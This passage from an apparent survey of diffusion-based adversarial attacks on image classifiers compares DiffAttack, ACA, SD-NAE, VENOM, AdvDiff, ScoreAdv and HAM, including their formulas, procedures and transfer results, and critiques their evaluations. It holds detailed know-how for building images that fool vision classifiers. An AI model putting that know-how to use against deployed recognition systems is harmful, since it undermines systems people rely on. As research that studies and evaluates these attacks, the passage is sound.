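$$\varrho(x)=\begin{cases}\tanh(1000x)/10000,&x<0\\ x,&0\le x\le1\\ \tanh(1000(x-1))/10001,&x>1.\end{cases}$$

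The last line must contain a misprint. A value of 1.01, slightly too bright, would become about 0.0001, which is almost black. The code has

$$\varrho(x)=\frac{\tanh(1000(x-1))+10000}{10001}\qquad\text{for }x>1,$$

which turns 1.01 into 1. The printed formula therefore lacks an added 10,000 in the numerator. Adding 1 to the whole fraction would also repair the brightness but would give 1.0001, just outside the range.

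Despite its purpose, the function behaves much like ordinary clipping. Its slope is 1 inside the range and about 0.1 just above the upper limit, but falls below 0.0002 one colour level above the limit, at $x=1+1/255$. Out-of-range pixels therefore provide a useful gradient only if they overshoot by less than about one level.

### Reconstruction, momentum and the boundary function

Nearly all of ACA's success comes from the change to the latent, because inversion and reconstruction alone cause few errors. Chen and colleagues tested ten classifiers on 1,000 photographs and on reconstructions of them with no adversarial change. The mean error rate was 6.83% on the photographs and 7.36% on the reconstructions. The largest rise was on MobileNet-v2, from 12.1% to 13.5%, while EfficientNet-b7 made slightly fewer errors on the reconstructions.

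They also tested momentum and the boundary function, with ViT-B as the surrogate. Adding momentum to a version with neither improved transfer considerably, and then adding the boundary function improved it further.

The ablation doesn't compare the boundary function with ordinary clipping. The function may help simply because it keeps colours in range, so that the search can't gain from values that are lost when the image is saved. The ablation also doesn't vary the parts that set ACA apart from earlier attacks, such as the skip gradient, the caption and the depth of inversion. Chen and colleagues say that momentum and boundary processing are not their main contributions.

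### Differences from DiffAttack

| | DiffAttack | ACA |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 5 of 20 steps | all 50 steps |
| Prompt | category name | generated caption |
| Guidance scale in denoising | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Updates to the latent | 30 | 10 |
| Limit on each latent value | none | 0.1 |
| Gradient through denoising | exact | replaced by a constant |
| Additional restraint | self-attention term | distance from the photograph |
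| Aid to transfer | cross-attention term | momentum |

Several of the other differences between DiffAttack and ACA result from how deeply each method inverts the image. DiffAttack uses a shallow inversion because changes to a deeply inverted latent can distort the image badly. ACA inverts deeply and keeps the image recognisable by tightly limiting changes to the latent.

DiffAttack's self-attention term protects the relations between parts of the picture, whereas ACA's limit applies to the noise latent, where no single value corresponds to a feature such as the fox's ear. A change of 0.1 in the latent might shade the snow in one photograph and redraw the ear in another. ACA also has a distance penalty that compares the pictures themselves, but it penalizes a change in the snow as much as an equally large change in the ear.

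Captions and category names also preserve different details of the photograph. In an illustration from the ACA paper, the generated caption for a picture in the category "fire engine" is "A lego fire truck with an american flag on it". The caption includes the flag and the toy bricks, which the category name would leave out. But a category name can be more exact about the object. BLIP-2 might describe the fox as "a fox standing in the snow", which is correct but fits a grey fox equally well.

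### When the main object changes

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ACA sometimes changes the main object in a picture. They suggest that BLIP-2's captions may have described those pictures poorly. If BLIP-2 captioned a fox as a dog, for example, guidance would pull the altered latent towards a dog.

In the SCA paper, Pan and colleagues show a photograph of a woman sitting in a sled with a man standing beside her. In ACA's version, the woman has disappeared. Pan and colleagues partly agree with the explanation about captions, since SCA uses a larger model to write more detailed ones. But they also attribute the change to the inversion, which is only approximate, and they found that small changes to the latent can alter the picture greatly.

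Experiments by Jiang and colleagues support the second explanation. An unaltered noise latent reproduced the photograph almost perfectly, but adding slight noise to the latent, especially adversarial noise, could produce an image that no longer resembled the photograph. The caption was the same in both cases, so a poor caption can't be the only cause.

The null-text embeddings may add to the problem. ACA tunes them so that denoising one particular latent reproduces the photograph, then changes that latent without retuning them. The embeddings are not guaranteed to correct the denoising path from the changed latent. The attacker also cannot protect a chosen part of the picture, such as the fox's face, and Chen and colleagues list the lack of fine-grained editing among ACA's limitations.

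## Can an attack work through the text prompt?

Text-based attacks can fool a classifier whose gradients they use, but they may transfer less well than attacks on the latent. DiffAttack and ACA both keep the prompt fixed and change the latent. Other methods optimise the prompt embedding, which then usually matches no real sentence, or search for ordinary words that lead to misclassified pictures. An attacker can also give an editing instruction such as "make it snow" and adjust how strongly the generator applies it.

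### How a gradient reaches the prompt

Stable Diffusion looks up a vector for each token of the prompt in a table. The text encoder turns these token embeddings into the prompt embedding $C$, which affects every denoising step. If $z_{t-1}=F_t(z_t,C)$ is one such step, the gradient of the classifier's error $J$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial C}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial C}.$$

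Each term in the sum is the prompt's influence through one denoising step, carried forward to the finished picture. The last step contributes directly to the prompt's gradient, whereas a gradient for the starting noise has to pass through every step. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) uses this property to optimise a token's vector while keeping the noise fixed.

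The gradient can pass back through the text encoder to the token embeddings, but it is not useful beyond the embedding table, where each word is looked up by its row number. Adjacent rows may hold unrelated words, so a small change in row number does not correspond to a small change in meaning.

Rounding to the nearest word can undo a gradient step. Suppose word vectors had only two entries, with "fox" at (1.0, 0.2) and "wolf" at (0.4, 0.8). A small gradient step might move "fox" to (0.95, 0.25), which doesn't stand for any word. The nearest word is still "fox", so rounding moves the vector back to (1.0, 0.2).

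*Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024), which attacks the generator rather than a classifier, works around this by keeping two versions of each vector. The first can move freely between words, and the second is the nearest real token, which the generator receives. Small changes to the first can add up until the nearest token changes.

### DiffAttack's comparison of text and latent

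Chen and colleagues tested a version of DiffAttack that changes the prompt embedding instead of the latent. They took the two labels that the surrogate classifier, Inception-v3, ranked highest for a photograph, which for the fox might be "red fox" and "kit fox". They tuned the null-text embeddings with the top label as the prompt, then switched the prompt to the second label and optimised its embedding so that the classifier would choose that label.

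| | Original photographs | Text changed | Latent changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy of Inception-v3 | 80.5% | 13.4% | 13.9% |
| Mean accuracy of ten unseen classifiers | 90.2% | 80.1% | 65.4% |
| FID | 57.8 | 58.8 | 62.3 |

The two versions fooled the surrogate about equally well, but the text version transferred worse to all ten unseen classifiers, by 9 to 20 percentage points. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer to text's limited control over small areas of a picture.

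The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of text, because the text version also targeted a particular wrong label and left out the cross-attention term. Both choices probably matter, because in the latent attack similar targeting lowered transfer by 5 points and removing the cross-attention term lowered it by 1.1. If these effects add up, they account for about 6 points of the 14.7-point gap between the text and latent versions.

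The text version also seems to have changed the pictures less. The soft-masked version of DiffAttack has the same FID as the text version, 58.8, and leaves unseen classifiers at 76.5% accuracy, only 3.6 points lower. FID is a crude way to match two attacks, but the comparison suggests that part of the gap comes from the size of the change.

Inception-v3 is also an unusual surrogate. DiffAttack images built on any of the eight other surrogates that Chen and colleagues tried reduce the accuracy of unseen classifiers to between 22% and 47%, far below the 65.4% here. One experiment with Inception-v3 shows that this text attack transferred poorly, but not that every attack on a prompt embedding will.

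As in ACA, Pan and colleagues avoid the prompt embedding to preserve the picture's meaning. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless include a prompt-embedding variant in APA.

### SD-NAE changes the word for the object

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SD-NAE*, optimise the vector of one word and generate a new picture, without using a photograph. The name refers to natural adversarial examples, meaning realistic pictures that a classifier gets wrong without any added pixel noise. The attack starts with random noise $z$ and a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a cat". It keeps the noise and every other word fixed, and changes the vector $e_k$ for "cat" to $\hat e_k$ by solving

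$$\min_{\hat e_k}\;L\big(f(G(z;\,E(e_0,\dots,\hat e_k,\dots,e_{K-1}))),\,y\big)+\lambda R(\hat e_k,e_k).$$

Here $E$ is the text encoder, $G$ the generator and $f$ the classifier. The loss $L$ falls as the classifier's prediction moves towards a chosen wrong label $y$, or away from "cat" if the attacker has no target label. The second term penalises distance from the original vector, so that the picture still shows a cat. Lin and colleagues found that they could often set its weight $\lambda$ to zero, because a short search can't move the vector far. Their 20 updates at a learning rate of 0.001 change each entry by at most about 0.02.

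SD-NAE started with 100 random ImageNet categories and kept the 25 for which ResNet-50 correctly classified at least 90% of the generated pictures. From these, it picked ten with clear meanings, including broccoli, gorilla and jellyfish, and prepared 20 noise latents for each that gave correctly classified pictures. SD-NAE fooled ResNet-50 in 43.5% of these 200 runs.

A run counted as a success if any picture along the way fooled the classifier and Lin and colleagues themselves judged that it still showed the right object, so each run had up to 20 chances. If ResNet-50 classified 95% of a category's pictures correctly, 20 unrelated pictures would include at least one error 64% of the time. Successive SD-NAE pictures resemble each other, so random changes would probably succeed less often. A control run with random changes of the same size would show how much the gradient contributes.

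Lin and colleagues also tried optimising the whole prompt embedding, with a success rate of 20%, and the noise latent, with a success rate of 10%. They suggest that changes to the whole embedding are partly wasted on irrelevant tokens, such as the padding after the prompt, and that the gradient propagates poorly to the latent through so many denoising steps.

This seems to contradict DiffAttack, in which altering the latent worked at least as well as altering the text. The difference may arise because DiffAttack alters a latent only five denoising steps from the finished picture, while SD-NAE's latent is pure noise, 20 steps away. The step size may matter too. Lin and colleagues report a single learning rate, and if they used it for all three variables, each latent value could move by only about 0.02, compared with roughly 0.3 in DiffAttack. Their comparison also covers only the classifier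 under attack, so it doesn't test DiffAttack's finding about transfer.

SD-NAE did better than Song and colleagues' older GAN approach. When Lin and colleagues applied that approach to BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, it succeeded in 14% of runs. SD-NAE took about a minute and 22 GB of graphics memory to generate one 128 by 128 picture. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) introduced SD-MIAE, which also optimises the token embeddings for the category name.

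### Searching for ordinary words

A search over real words can work without gradients. In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) fill in a template with slots for the animal's number, colour, appearance and gesture, and for the background, weather and viewing angle. The animal's name stays fixed. Because the search needs only the generated images and the classifier's outputs, it works with commercial generators such as Midjourney, whose weights are not public.

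They use a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection and recombination. For each animal, it runs as follows.

1. Write 20 prompts with random words in the slots.
2. Generate pictures from each prompt and score it by its success rate plus 0.1 times the pictures' similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP measures the similarity.
3. Create new prompts by mixing words from two parent prompts, with high-scoring prompts more likely to become parents.
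4. Replace each word with another of the same type with a probability of 1%.
5. Remove two words of the lowest-scoring prompt from the vocabulary, so that later rounds need fewer pictures.
6. Repeat for up to eight generations.

Zhu and colleagues then generated 160 pictures for each of ten animals and tested ResNet-101 on them. It misclassified 84.7% of the pictures from optimised prompts, 36.5% of those from prompts with random words, and 4.1% of those from plain requests such as "generate an image of dog". Random words alone therefore cause many errors, and optimising the prompts more than doubles the error rate.

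The result is easier to interpret than a changed vector. Words such as "foggy", "humid" and "stretching" often appeared in successful prompts, and Zhu and colleagues found that the same conditions caused errors on real photographs.

The similarity score does little to keep the true label correct. With eight pictures per prompt, one more misclassified picture raises the overall score by 0.125, while the similarity term can add at most 0.1. The search would therefore favor a prompt that causes one more error, even if similarity fell sharply. The animal stays in the picture mainly because the prompt names it, and a generator may draw it badly in fog or in an odd pose.

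### Instruct2Attack adjusts an edit

*Instruct2Attack* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) starts with a photograph and a written instruction, which GPT-4 can supply, and uses a diffusion model trained to edit pictures. The model receives the photograph's encoding $c_I$ and the instruction's embedding $c_L$ at each denoising step, so it doesn't need DDIM inversion and can start from random noise.

The attack changes neither the words nor their embedding. It adjusts how strongly the photograph and the instruction guide each part of the latent:

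$$\begin{aligned}\tilde e=\;&\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing,\varnothing)+s_I\,\alpha\odot\big(\epsilon_\theta(c_I,\varnothing)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing,\varnothing)\big)\\&+s_T\,\beta\odot\big(\epsilon_\theta(c_I,c_L)-\epsilon_\theta(c_I,\varnothing)\big).\end{aligned}$$

The numbers $s_I$ and $s_T$ are ordinary guidance scales. The attack optimises $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to make the classifier err, subject to a limit on the perceptual difference between the edited picture and the photograph. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have one entry between 0 and 1 for every value in the latent.

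For the fox, the instruction might be "make it snow". The model applies the instruction at full strength where $\beta$ is 1, and the instruction has no effect where $\beta$ is 0. Lowering $\alpha$ weakens the influence of the original photograph. The attack can therefore put heavy snow around the legs and leave the face clear if this misleads the classifier. It can't strengthen either kind of guidance beyond its normal level or reverse it.

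Liu and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet classifiers, including a Swin-L that was then the strongest model on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers trained to resist attacks. They report that the attack cut the model's accuracy to 4.98%, compared with 59.56% under RobustBench's standard attack, which makes small pixel changes. The result shows that training against small pixel changes gave this model little protection from adversarial edits.

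An instruction can also make the original label wrong. A red fox is still a red fox after "make it snow", but it may not be after "make its coat grey". ObjectAdv's prompt switching raises the same problem when the new prompt names another species.

### VENOM uses text only for the content

Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, describe their method as text-driven because a prompt determines what the picture shows. The prompt itself is not under attack. VENOM changes the latent after each denoising step by adding a multiple of the classifier's gradient:

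$$z^*_{t-1}=z_{t-1}+s\,v_t,\qquad v_t=0.5\,v_{t+1}+0.5\,g_t .$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient that raises the probability of a wrong label, $v_t$ is a running average of such gradients, and $s$ sets the strength. Unless the user picks a label, VENOM targets the one the classifier ranks second. The attack pauses once the partly denoised picture fools the classifier and resumes if further denoising undoes the error. After two failed attempts, the attack stays on throughout. Without the pauses, FID rises from 14.5 to 32.5.

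VENOM can either generate a picture from random noise or edit a photograph after DDIM inversion. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues tested the editing mode on the same 1,000 photographs used to test DiffAttack. VENOM fooled ResNet-50 on 98.7% of them, compared with 94.3% for DiffAttack in the same test.

In generation mode, VENOM made five pictures for each of 466 ImageNet categories, 2,330 in all. Its success rate against ResNet-50 was 99.2%, but the pictures fooled three unseen classifiers only 35% to 51% of the time. Even those lower rates are hard to interpret, because ResNet-50 misclassified many of the generated pictures before any attack.

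### When there is no original photograph

An attack on a photograph starts with a picture whose label someone has already checked. Researchers can exclude photographs that the classifier already gets wrong, and viewers can compare the result with the original. A newly generated picture lacks both safeguards, and its label comes from the prompt. If the generator draws a dog for the prompt "red fox" and the classifier labels it "dog", the test counts a correct classification as a successful attack.

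Generators make such mistakes often. In tests by Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-50 correctly classified only 40% of the unattacked pictures across all 1,000 categories. The figure was still only 72% after they removed categories that seemed ambiguous, such as "drake" and "black widow", by testing whether ResNet-50 recognised the generated picture. Some of the errors were probably the classifier's rather than the generator's, but we can't tell how many from accuracy alone.

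Longer prompts may help. *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates images for tests that tell people from automated programs. Du, Liu and colleagues found that short prompts often produced the wrong content, so they use a language model to expand a category name into a sentence such as "A goldfish swims in the bowl".

The attack itself can also make the generator draw the wrong thing. SD-NAE's gradient passes through the whole generator, and Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* that this makes it hard to tell whether the attack has fooled the classifier or the generator. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* uses a similar search to find such generator failures deliberately.

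VENOM's tests suggest that this happened often with SD-NAE. Pictures that SD-NAE built to fool ResNet-50 did so 55.2% of the time, but they also fooled Inception-v3 57.3% of the time and an MLP-Mixer 61.5%. An attack normally works best on the classifier it was built on, but we would expect roughly equal rates if many pictures no longer showed the object. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues judged nearly half of the SD-NAE pictures invalid, and concluded that unless people removed the invalid pictures, only the results on the attacked classifier were reliable.

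Hu and colleagues propose a partial remedy. For every attacked picture, the method must also supply a similar picture without the attack, called an exemplar. Their relative success rate counts only cases in which the classifier gets the exemplar right:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{relative}}=\frac{\text{pairs with a correct exemplar and a successful attack}}{\text{pairs with a correct exemplar}} .$$

Suppose an attack generates 100 pictures of foxes and the classifier gets 60 of them wrong. If the classifier gets 70 exemplars right and the attack succeeds on 35 of those, the relative rate is 50%. The other 25 errors don't count because the classifier also got their exemplars wrong.

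They also change what counts as an error. Under the usual rule, an attack succeeds if the classifier calls a great white shark a tiger shark. Their harder test uses broader labels such as "shark", and the attack succeeds only if the classifier's answer falls outside that group. A red fox that came out looking like a kit fox would no longer count as a success if the broader label were "fox".

The results below use ResNet-50 as the surrogate and are averaged over six classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself. InSUR is Hu and colleagues' own attack, which also changes the latent during denoising. LPIPS compares each attacked picture with its exemplar in the ordinary test.

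| Attack | All errors | Relative ASR | Relative ASR, broader label | LPIPS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SD-NAE | 62.9% | 47.4% | 31.8% | 0.457 |
| VENOM | 65.5% | 34.4% | 34.9% | 0.023 |
| InSUR | 84.9% | 62.0% | 47.9% | 0.031 |

Whether SD-NAE or VENOM ranks higher depends on the measure. VENOM causes slightly more errors in total, but SD-NAE leads by 13 points when the exemplar must be correct. With the broader labels, VENOM is slightly ahead again.

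The table also gives a rough upper limit on how often the exemplars were correct. For VENOM, the classifiers still got 34.5% of all pictures right, including 65.6% of those with correct exemplars. At most about 53% of its exemplars (34.5/65.6) were therefore correct. The same calculation gives about 71% for SD-NAE and 40% for InSUR, so InSUR's lead is based on a minority of its pictures.

A correct exemplar is good evidence about the attacked picture only if the two look alike. VENOM and InSUR pictures stay close to their exemplars, but SD-NAE's LPIPS of 0.457 indicates that its pictures look very different from theirs. An SD-NAE exemplar may clearly show a fox while the attacked picture shows something else, and the attack would still count as a success under the relative rate.

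## Can the attack be applied at every denoising step?

An attack can be applied at every denoising step, but attacking the early steps helps little because the image is still too noisy for the classifier to recognize. It is less clear whether attacking every step fools unseen classifiers more often than changing a single latent does. DiffAttack and ACA each update one latent many times at the same denoising step, then run the remaining steps. In a step-wise attack, the generator removes some noise at each step, the attack shifts the result towards a wrong label, and the generator continues from there. VENOM and several methods that need no text prompt work this way.

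### Class guidance with a wrong label

In ordinary classifier guidance, each nudge raises the probability of the category that the user wants to see. Dai, Liang and Xiao, in *AdvDiff*, which they presented at the ECCV conference in 2024, keep the generator working on the true category and nudge towards a wrong one:

$$x^*_{t-1}=x_{t-1}+s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1}).$$

Here $x_{t-1}$ is the partly denoised picture of, say, a red fox, and $p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1})$ is the probability the target classifier gives to a wrong label $y_a$, such as "kit fox". The number $s$ sets the strength, and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise the sampler adds at this step.

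The factor $\sigma_t^2$ comes from Bayes' rule. Before the attack, each value $x$ of the next picture follows a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The attack weights that distribution by the probability of the wrong label. If the logarithm of this probability is roughly a straight line with slope $g$, then

$$e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}\cdot e^{\,g(x-\mu)}\;\propto\;e^{-(x-\mu-\sigma^2 g)^2/2\sigma^2},$$

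which is the same Gaussian with its mean moved by $\sigma^2g$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $g=5$ the shift is 0.05, or half a standard deviation, so the nudged value is one the sampler could easily have drawn by chance.

The method is appealing in theory because the classifier already mislabels a few of the pictures that a generator might draw for "red fox", and the guidance makes those few more likely. This argument depends on the guidance making only small changes, and Dai and colleagues saw unrealistic pictures when they set its strength very high.

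The nudges also shrink as the classifier assigns more probability, $p_a$, to the wrong label. For a classifier with a softmax output, the derivative of $\log p_a$ with respect to the wrong label's logit is $1-p_a$, which is 0.99 when $p_a$ is 1% and 0.05 when $p_a$ is 95%.

With deterministic DDIM sampling, $\sigma_t$ is zero, so the rule as written would have no effect. Dai and colleagues give a separate version of the algorithm for DDIM.

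### Why noisy pictures mislead the classifier

A classifier learns from clean photographs, but a step-wise attack gives it noisy images for most of the denoising process. When $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ is 0.5, the fox appears at half its contrast under noise with a weight of 0.87. The noise obscures the fur and outlines that the classifier normally uses, so the gradient mostly reflects the classifier's response to noise. In their ablation, Dai and colleagues found guidance ineffective in the early steps for this reason.

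Ordinary classifier guidance avoids the problem by training a classifier on noisy images. An attacker can't retrain the target classifier but could train a noise-tolerant substitute, which Dai and colleagues leave for future work.

A remedy that takes less computation is to give the classifier an estimate of the finished picture, $\hat x_0$, which the first half of a DDIM step computes from a single noise prediction. This removes the visible grain, but an early estimate still tends to look like a blurred average of many possible foxes. It is unreliable because any error in the predicted noise is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. That factor is about 14.6 at the noisiest step of Stable Diffusion, 1.7 when $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ is 0.5, and 0.3 when it is 0.95.

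Computing the exact gradient with respect to $x_t$ requires backpropagating through both the classifier and the noise predictor. An attack can skip the noise predictor by taking the gradient at $\hat x_0$ and adding it directly to the noisy image, which is the same kind of shortcut as ACA's skip gradient.

### AdvDiffuser runs a pixel attack between steps

*AdvDiffuser*, published at ICCV 2023, predates AdvDiff and uses a cruder rule. After each denoising step, it runs projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard repeated pixel attack, on the partly denoised picture. PGD follows the sign of the gradient, so its steps don't shrink as the attack nears success. It stops as soon as the classifier is wrong, and the total change at each denoising step must stay within an $L_2$ distance that is always smaller than the noise scale at that step. On ImageNet, there are 400 denoising steps with up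 to 25 PGD rounds in each, or as many as 10,000 gradient calculations per picture.

The method can start from random noise alone or also take a photograph. For a photograph it makes a mask $m$ with Grad-CAM, a technique that uses a classifier's gradients to find the regions that matter most for a label. At each step it adds the right amount of noise to the original photograph, giving $x^{ref}_{t-1}$, and blends that with the attacked picture $\tilde x_{t-1}$:

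$$x_{t-1}=m\odot x^{ref}_{t-1}+(1-m)\odot\tilde x_{t-1}.$$

Where the mask is near 1, the fox comes from the photograph. Where it is near 0, the attack has a free hand.

The experiments gave the attack full access to the target, so they don't measure transfer. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack cut the accuracy of three adversarially trained classifiers to between 0.2% and 0.6%. Ordinary pixel attacks with a limit of 4 levels leave their accuracy at 29% to 38%. With faces generated from noise, the attack fooled an adversarially trained gender classifier 99.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for Song and colleagues' older GAN attack.

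The results on CIFAR-10 are weaker than the paper's claim of nearly 100% success. The relevant table labels its figures as success rates, but they make sense only as remaining accuracy, and for three robust classifiers that is 10% to 12%. (If they were success rates, the attack would have failed on about nine pictures in ten.)

### AdvDiff also changes the starting noise

AdvDiff has a second guidance term, which acts on the starting noise after the picture is finished. The attack generates a complete picture $x_0$, asks the classifier about it, and moves the noise it started from:

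$$x_T\leftarrow x_T+a\,\bar\sigma_T^2\,\nabla_{x_0}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_0).$$

Here $a$ sets the strength and $\bar\sigma_T$ is the noise scale at the start. The attack then generates another picture from the new noise, for five rounds on ImageNet and ten on the handwritten digits of MNIST. This term avoids the problem with noisy pictures because the classifier receives a finished one. But it applies the gradient at $x_0$ unchanged to $x_T$, as ACA does. Dai and colleagues found that the step-wise guidance already succeeds often, and they recommend few rounds because more rounds lower the picture quality.

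AdvDiff starts from noise and a category rather than a photograph, so its labels have the weakness described in the previous section. On ImageNet it fooled ResNet-50 99.8% of the time and took 9.2 seconds per picture. Its FID was 16.2, compared with 12.3 for the same generator without an attack.

However, the attack transferred poorly to other classifiers. Images generated against ResNet-50 with a chosen wrong label fooled Inception-v3 14.9% of the time and ViT-B 17.8%. An untargeted version, which only pushes away from the true label, reached 42.7% and 36.0%, but FID rose to 22.8. DiffAttack's experiments with rival category names showed a similar pattern.

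Dai and colleagues argue that PGD steps like AdvDiffuser's disrupt generation and that the guidance in their own method, AdvDiff, does not. In their tests, AdvDiffuser had a worse FID (26.8) and lower precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones (0.70 against 0.90). This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because they tested their own implementation of AdvDiffuser. Because AdvDiffuser is an untargeted attack, the fair comparison is with untargeted AdvDiff, where the gap shrinks to 4 points of FID and 0.15 of precision.

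### ScoreAdv brings back the photograph

*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) combines the two earlier methods. It takes the update rule and the noise adjustment from AdvDiff and, like AdvDiffuser, blends in a photograph through a mask. ScoreCAM computes the mask without gradients. It enlarges each of the classifier's internal feature maps to the size of the photograph and dims the parts of the photograph that the map doesn't highlight. If the dimmed photograph still scores highly as "red fox", the map gets a large weight. The mask is the weighted sum of the maps.

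The choice of mask affected appearance more than success. In attacks on ResNet-50, replacing Grad-CAM with ScoreCAM lowered FID from 56.8 to 44.9 and raised success from 92.6% to 97.6% on ResNet-50 and from 43.1% to 46.7% on Inception-v3. Huang and Tang did not include an unmasked version in this comparison.

Huang and Tang used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ten classifiers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv fooled the other nine 51.2% of the time on average, compared with 49.7% for AdvDiff and 45.6% for both DiffAttack and AdvDiffuser. With three other surrogates, it beat AdvDiff by 5 to 7 percentage points. Huang and Tang describe these as targeted attacks, but the transfer figures almost certainly count any misclassification as a success, because even plain PGD scores 34% on Mixer-L, which misclassifies nearly a quarter of unmodified photographs.

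ScoreAdv's published procedure is hard to reconcile with how little its images change. Like AdvDiffuser's, it starts from pure noise even when there is a photograph, so regions where the mask is zero receive nothing from the original and the generator would have to invent them. Yet ScoreAdv's average PSNR of 30.8 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 7 levels out of 255, which is too small for an invented background. The experiments probably keep more of the photograph than the printed algorithm does, perhaps because the mask is rarely zero or because they start from a partly noised photograph.

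ScoreAdv uses the clean-image estimate only for face recognition. In describing that attack, Huang and Tang explain that the noisy picture is a bad input for a network trained on clean ones, but their rule for classifiers still takes the gradient at the noisy picture. In the face tests, an attack built on one recognition network fooled two others on 83.9% and 97.5% of LFW portraits, compared with 26.3% and 24.0% for the best of seven rival attacks. Those rivals don't use a generator to redraw the face, and part of ScoreAdv's lead could come from portraits that really do look more like the target person.

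### Diff-PGD turns the arrangement inside out

Diff-PGD, the method of *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (NeurIPS 2023), is a pixel attack that uses a diffusion model in each round. It starts from a photograph and optimises its pixels, alternating gradient steps with diffusion edits that add some noise and remove it again. The classifier therefore receives only edited pictures that have been fully denoised.

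The method's main limitation, according to the paper, is the computation needed to pass a gradient back through the edit. The constant derivative mentioned earlier reduces this computation. The method can alter a whole picture or only a chosen region, and the paper also applies it to attacks in the physical world.

### Perturbing a photograph's whole path

The methods so far don't use inversion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, start from an inverted photograph, as DiffAttack does, but change the latent at every denoising step. They call DiffAttack and ACA single-point attacks and compare the denoising after the perturbation to a free fall, in which small errors build up uncorrected. Their attack, HAM, works as follows.

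1. Invert the photograph through 12 steps of a 30-step schedule, with no prompt, and store the clean latent at each step.
2. From the current latent, simulate all the remaining denoising steps, decode the result and compute the gradient of the surrogate's error.
3. Add momentum from earlier gradients, then remove the part that points along the predicted noise.
4. Move each value in the latent by 0.035 at first, and by less as the noise level falls.
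5. Reset the mean and spread of each latent channel to those of the stored clean latent.
6. Denoise by one step and return to step 2.

HAM thus deals with noisy pictures the most thoroughly, since the classifier always receives a fully denoised image. Even so, it simulates only 78 denoising steps in total (12 in the first round, 11 in the second, and so on), while DiffAttack's 30 updates run through five steps each, for a total of 150. HAM took 21.6 seconds per picture and DiffAttack 29.9.

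The projection in step 3 is meant to keep the latent on the surface of plausible latents. With $g$ for the gradient and $n$ for the predicted noise, which Wang and colleagues treat as perpendicular to that surface, it is

$$g\leftarrow g-\frac{g\cdot n}{\|n\|^2}\,n .$$

HAM then takes only the signs of the result, which partly undoes the projection. If $g=(3,1,0)$ and $n=(1,1,1)$, the projected gradient is about $(1.67,-0.33,-1.33)$, which is perpendicular to $n$, but its sign vector $(1,-1,-1)$ is not. Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem that the gradient already lies almost entirely along the surface, in which case the projection would remove little.

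Step 5 borrows from style transfer. For the attacked latent $\hat z_t$ and the stored clean latent $z_t^*$, each channel becomes

$$\hat z_t\leftarrow\mu(z^*_t)+\sigma(z^*_t)\,\frac{\hat z_t-\mu(\hat z_t)}{\sigma(\hat z_t)} ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. The pattern of the change survives, but an overall shift does not, so HAM should find it hard to fool a classifier by tinting the whole photograph.

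HAM also doesn't use the prompt during denoising. In each attention block, it replaces cross-attention with a second pass of self-attention, on the view that an ambiguous prompt shifts the latent in the wrong direction.

### How much of the gain comes from the extra steps

Wang and colleagues report 10% to 20% better transfer relative to DiffAttack's success rates, but the gains vary more than that range suggests. The averages below cover the nine classifiers other than the surrogate. They count photographs that a classifier already got wrong as successes, so with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, unaltered photographs would score 11.9%.

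| Surrogate | DiffAttack | ACA | HAM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 60.4% | 63.9% | 66.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 59.4% | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 34.5% | 62.3% | 56.1% |
| Swin-B | 59.7% | 63.2% | 63.4% |

HAM improves on DiffAttack by 10%, 14%, 63% and 6% in relative terms, or by between 4 and 22 percentage points. It improves on ACA by at most 6 points, and ACA transfers better with Inception-v3. But HAM's images stay much closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of about 0.20 compared with 0.72 for ACA.

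The paper's ablation measures the components added to the multi-step attack but not the effect of attacking at every step, because even its simplest version perturbs several steps, using ordinary prompt guidance. Replacing the prompt with self-attention lowered FID from 69.7 to 62.9 but did not on its own improve transfer. Momentum and projection then improved transfer, and resetting the channel statistics improved both transfer and FID. The simplest version's FID of 69.7 is worse than DiffAttack's 62.9 for the same surrogate, which suggests that perturbing every step harms the image until the other components repair it.

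Wang and colleagues provide more direct support by comparing noise predictions along a clean path and an attacked one. The predictions diverged much further under single-point attacks, especially at the last step. This is evidence about stability, but a stable path does not necessarily produce an image that transfers to other classifiers. A cleaner test would keep every component of HAM but make all twelve updates to the first latent. Jiang and colleagues' APA combines step-wise guidance with guidance over the whole trajectory, which also suggests that the two approaches can work together.

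### Attacking with yes-or-no answers

Every attack above needs gradients, from either the target or a surrogate. Two methods from 2026 replace them with queries to the target.

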